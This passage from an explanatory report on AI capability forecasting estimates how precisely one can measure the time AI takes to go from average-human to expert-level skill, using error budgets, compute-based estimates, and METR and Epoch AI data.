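ρ × z₁ + √(1 − ρ²) × z₂.

A correlation of 0.5 should narrow the range to about 1.6 to 5.2 years.

An analyst who has the raw data doesn't have to guess how errors in the width and growth rate are correlated. Epoch AI bootstrapped the trend in how long developers train language models, using 38 models released after 2020. The same method can produce the crossing time if each run calculates both the width and the growth rate from the same resampled set of models. Errors that affect both will then cancel to the right extent. Bootstrapping can't reveal errors shared by every model in the data, or a future change in growth.

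Online tools such as Guesstimate can do the same calculation without programming. Guesstimate's *Input Types* explains how to enter a range such as "1 to 4" and choose its distribution. The lognormal option treats the ends as the 5th and 95th percentiles, as in the example. The normal option also treats them as a 90% range, but it centres the width on 2.5 OOMs instead of 2, so choosing it by mistake would raise the central crossing time from 2.9 to 3.6 years.

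Epoch AI published a larger simulation of this kind to estimate when AI might change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Each run draws values for the compute such AI would need and for the growth of spending, hardware and algorithms, then moves forward a year at a time until effective compute reaches that requirement. This avoids dividing by a growth rate, so a run in which growth stalls never reaches the target. The results are skewed towards late dates, with a 10% chance by 2025, a median of 2029 and a 90% chance only by 2084. Limits on spending and algorithmic progress probably explain part of the long tail, since they slow growth in runs that have not yet reached the target.

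About 9% of the runs did not reach the target by 2100. Until January 2024, Epoch AI left such runs out of its published distribution, so its percentages applied only if this kind of AI arrived by 2100. Leaving them out of these results would move the 90% date from 2084 to before 2050.

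## Adding up the errors for a fast and a slow crossing

With realistic inputs, the direct route's estimate of a two-year crossing is typically off by about six months. Most of that error comes from the human marks. Release lags and gaps between models matter more for faster crossings and hardly at all for ones that take decades.

### A budget for a 24-month crossing

Suppose AI takes 24 months to cross between two marks on the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's capability scale. The best models gain 0.82 units a year on this scale, so the marks are 1.64 units apart. The errors in the second column of this table are assumptions, not measurements.

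| Source of error | Assumption | Error in the crossing time | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release lags | standard deviation of 2 months at each mark | 2.8 months | 21% |
| Gaps between models | 4 months at each mark | 1.6 months | 7% |
| Human marks | standard deviation of 0.25 units at each mark | 5.2 months | 72% |
| Total | all errors independent | 6.1 months | 100% |

At 0.82 units a year, AI takes 3.7 months to gain 0.25 units. Two independent errors of that size combine to 3.7 × √2, or 5.2 months. The total error is a quarter of the crossing time, which gives a 90% range of about 14 to 34 months.

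The assumed error of 0.25 units in the human marks matters most and is the hardest to justify. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* fits a formula that converts capability into METR's time horizons. By that formula, after adjusting for the lab's smaller units, 0.25 units is about the difference between a model that can handle two-hour tasks and one that can handle four-hour tasks. The lab's error bars for its human groups show how far a group's capability can move before the fit gets 5% worse, but not how much the result would change with other people. Most groups have only two to four scores, so an error of 0.5 units is plausible, and it would raise the total to 10.9 months.

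The total would be smaller if the same flaw pushed both marks in the same direction. For example, poor pay might lower the scores of average people and experts alike. If the errors in the two marks had a correlation of 0.5, the total would fall to 4.9 months.

A change in AI's rate of improvement has the opposite effect. If the rate doubled halfway through the 24 months, as it nearly did on Epoch AI's index in April 2024, an error of 0.25 units would equal 5.5 months at the lower mark and 2.7 months at the upper one. The total error would rise to 7.0 months.

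The error budget leaves out errors in the AI's own scores, which are small when an index combines many tests. On Epoch AI's index, the 90% interval is 140.9 to 143.7 for o1 and 142.6 to 147.3 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The record rises by 14 points a year, so these intervals imply standard errors of about 0.7 and 1.2 months. Including them would raise the total error only from 6.1 to 6.3 months.

The budget also covers only random errors. If release lags fell from seven months to one, the change would add a bias of six months, as large as all the random errors combined.

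### The same distance in six months or 30 years

If AI took 30 years to cover the same 1.64 units, it would gain 0.055 units a year. An error of 0.25 units in one mark would then move its crossing date by 4.6 years. This table changes only the speed.

| Source of error | 6-month crossing | 24-month crossing | 30-year crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release lags | 2.8 months | 2.8 months | 2.8 months |
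| Gaps between models | 1.6 months | 1.6 months | 1.6 months |
| Human marks | 1.3 months | 5.2 months | 6.5 years |
| Total | 3.5 months | 6.1 months | 6.5 years |
| Total as a share of the crossing | 59% | 25% | 22% |

The human marks cause an error of 22% at every speed. Slower progress makes the crossing longer, but it also turns the same score error into more time, so the speed cancels:

proportional error from the marks = √2 × error in each mark / distance between the marks.

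Release lags and gaps together add 3.3 months of error, however long the crossing takes. This is larger than the error from the marks if the crossing takes less than about 15 months, but it is less than 1% of the result for a 30-year crossing.

The formula also shows that marks set close together give a poor measurement, however fast AI is improving. The lab's skilled generalist and domain expert are only 1.00 unit apart, so an error of 0.25 units in each would make the crossing time between them uncertain by 35%.

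Chess is a real example of a slow crossing. Programs went from about 800 Elo in 1957 to 2902 in 2006, an average gain of 43 points a year. The two unsourced diagrams of early programs differ by at least 200 points. At that pace, 200 points is nearly five years of progress, far longer than any plausible release lag.

The upper mark in chess is less sensitive to the choice of human record. Magnus Carlsen set a later record of 2882 in 2014, but Rybka's 2902 was above that too, so using it gives the same year. AI Impacts thinks Carlsen's rating is probably higher than it would have been without chess programs, because top players learn from them. The human level can therefore change during a crossing that lasts decades.

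The four-month gaps are unrealistically short for old games. If Go programs were equally likely to have reached beginner level at any time between 1968 and 1987, the standard deviation of that date would be 5.5 years, almost as large as the error from the human marks in the 30-year example.

### How the compute route compares

The compute route is usually less precise than the direct route. When the width is uncertain by a factor of two and compute grows four- to sixfold a year, the compute route's 90% range runs from about half the median to about twice the median. For a median of 24 months, that is about 12 to 49 months, compared with 14 to 34 months for the direct route.

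The compute-based estimate, however, has errors that are nearly all proportional to the length of the crossing, so under these assumptions it is more precise for crossings of less than about nine months. This advantage may not be real, because compute growth is much harder to measure over such short periods.

For a crossing that has already happened, an analyst with good dates should therefore normally prefer the direct route.

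### When the two routes agree

The width in OOMs and the time between the crossing dates both depend on the distance between the human marks. If a researcher places the expert mark too high, both routes give a crossing time that is too long, so they could agree on about two years when the true time is shorter.

In the 24-month example, the direct route alone has an error of 6.1 months. Combining it with a compute estimate that uses the same marks, and giving more weight to the more precise route, reduces the error only to 6.0 months because the 22% error from the marks remains. With two fully independent estimates, the error would fall to 5.3 months.

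The overlap is greater when the routes also share their models and test scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes a model's capability as

C = k ln F + b,

where F is training compute, k is the capability gained each time ln F rises by one, and b represents the quality of the software. If ln F grows by r a year and b by s, capability grows by v = kr + s a year. Now let R be the distance between the human marks. The width in effective compute is R / k, in natural-logarithm units, and effective compute grows by r + s / k, which equals v / k. The crossing time is therefore

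(R / k) / (v / k) = R / v.

Because k cancels, the result is the distance between the marks divided by the speed at which AI's scores rise. This is the same calculation as the direct route, except that it uses a straight line instead of two dates. The compute data affect the answer only if the analyst takes r, s or k from another source.

For example, the paper's central figures of 0.168 for k, 0.297 for s and fivefold yearly growth in compute give a v of 0.57 units a year. The paper's direct measurement of progress is 0.55 units a year. Crossing a human range of 1.54 units would take 2.7 years at the first speed and 2.8 at the second. The results agree because *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* calculated s from the same rising scores.

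The two estimates in the example share the error from the marks, which cancels when they are compared, so they should rarely differ by more than a factor of about 2.2. A bigger difference would suggest a mistake, such as dividing a width in effective compute by the growth in raw compute.

A better check would use different people, tests and models for each route. The 2.1-year estimate from Redwood Research's figures partly does this, since its evidence includes school exams and Go. But it covers three standard deviations of human skill, which may not match the gap between the lab's average human and its domain expert.

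### What better data would change

The best way to reduce the total error depends on how fast AI crosses from average to expert skill. The next table shows the total error if analysts knew exactly when training ended, cut the error in each human mark from 0.25 to 0.1 units, or did both.

| Data available | 6-month crossing | 24-month crossing | 30-year crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| As assumed above | 3.5 months | 6.1 months | 6.5 years |
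| Exact training-end dates | 2.1 months | 5.4 months | 6.5 years |
| Better human marks | 3.3 months | 3.9 months | 2.6 years |
| Both | 1.7 months | 2.6 months | 2.6 years |

Developers could record training-end dates with almost no effort, since they already know them. The obstacle is secrecy, because the date shows rivals how long a company has had a model. STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, already asks companies to name the exact version tested and to state how long they allowed for interpreting the results before release. They could report the training-end date alongside these. When details are too sensitive to publish, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that companies show them to an independent body, which then provides a statement for the report. Companies could do the same with dates, but outside analysts would still need the date itself, or at least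 a range, to correct a crossing time.

Better human baselines would reduce the error more for any crossing longer than about a year, but they are much more expensive. If sampling were the only problem, cutting the error from 0.25 to 0.1 units would take about six times as many people. Published percentiles would also help, and the large sample of adults that Google DeepMind proposes would supply them for general skills. Burnell and colleagues also want the tasks kept private and checked by an independent party, which adds to the cost.

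This is harder for the best models, because the tasks used to test them take people so long. When METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, the number that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. Five of the 31 had measured human times, down from six of the 14, and METR relied on estimates for the rest.

### Testing old models again

Scoring old and new models in the same way reduces a different error, one treated as negligible in the budget. METR's update shows that this error can be large. On the new tasks, the estimated time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

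If the lower mark is a time horizon of ten minutes and the upper mark is two hours, the crossing is a factor of 12, or 3.6 doublings. It takes 19 months at the old pace and 15 at the new one. The four-month difference is larger than the error from release lags in the budget. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the new figure is not simply a correction of the old one.

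Retesting 14 models one after another would take three to six months at METR's usual one to two weeks per model. METR got new results for o1-preview and one early GPT-4 only because it had used its old testing software to run them on the new tasks before OpenAI withdrew them.

Reanalysing stored results takes much less work. In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical model that had inflated its time-horizon estimates for recent models. The correction, which required no new test runs, lowered some of these estimates by up to 20% but had less effect on older models. At a doubling time of 131 days, a 20% reduction equals about six weeks of progress.

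A common method also has to set how much money or time each test-taker can use. In a review of ways to measure AI ability, METR suggests that on most tasks today, AI does better than people on small budgets and people do better on large ones. AI could therefore have passed the expert mark for an hour's work but not for a week's, so a crossing date is hard to interpret without the budget. However, fixing one budget for every model can hide what newer models could do with more.

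### Following one developer

An analyst can also use only one company's models. If that company treats its releases consistently, the lags at the two marks will be similar and mostly cancel. Reducing the lag error from 2.8 months to one month would bring the total error for the 24-month crossing down to 5.5 months. But the result would be the time that company took, and a rival may have passed either mark earlier. Companies also sometimes change their release habits, as Anthropic did when it withheld Mythos Preview.

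Anthropic has tried this with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes many internal tests. It fitted one straight line to its earlier record-setting models and another to its later ones, and compared the slopes. Progress had sped up by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3, depending on which of three models it used as the breakpoint. A distance that took 24 months at the earlier speed would take 13 months with the smallest speed-up and less than six with the largest.

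The estimate varies so much partly because one company has few record-setting models. Mythos Preview's score is also uncertain because most of the tests were too easy for it. Anthropic considers the choice of tests the greatest source of uncertainty. Claude Opus 4.7, released shortly after Mythos Preview, was back near the earlier trend.

### Publishing ranges

Giving a range of dates takes little effort and stops readers from treating a bound as a measurement, though it doesn't reduce any error. Grace does this for Go, listing the beginner's date as "<1987" and the crossing time as ">30" years. However, such entries are harder to average or graph.

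A range should also include the error in the human marks. For the lab's 29-month crossing from the average human to the domain expert, errors of 0.25 units in each mark give a 90% range of about 20 to 38 months, even with perfect release dates and no gaps between models.
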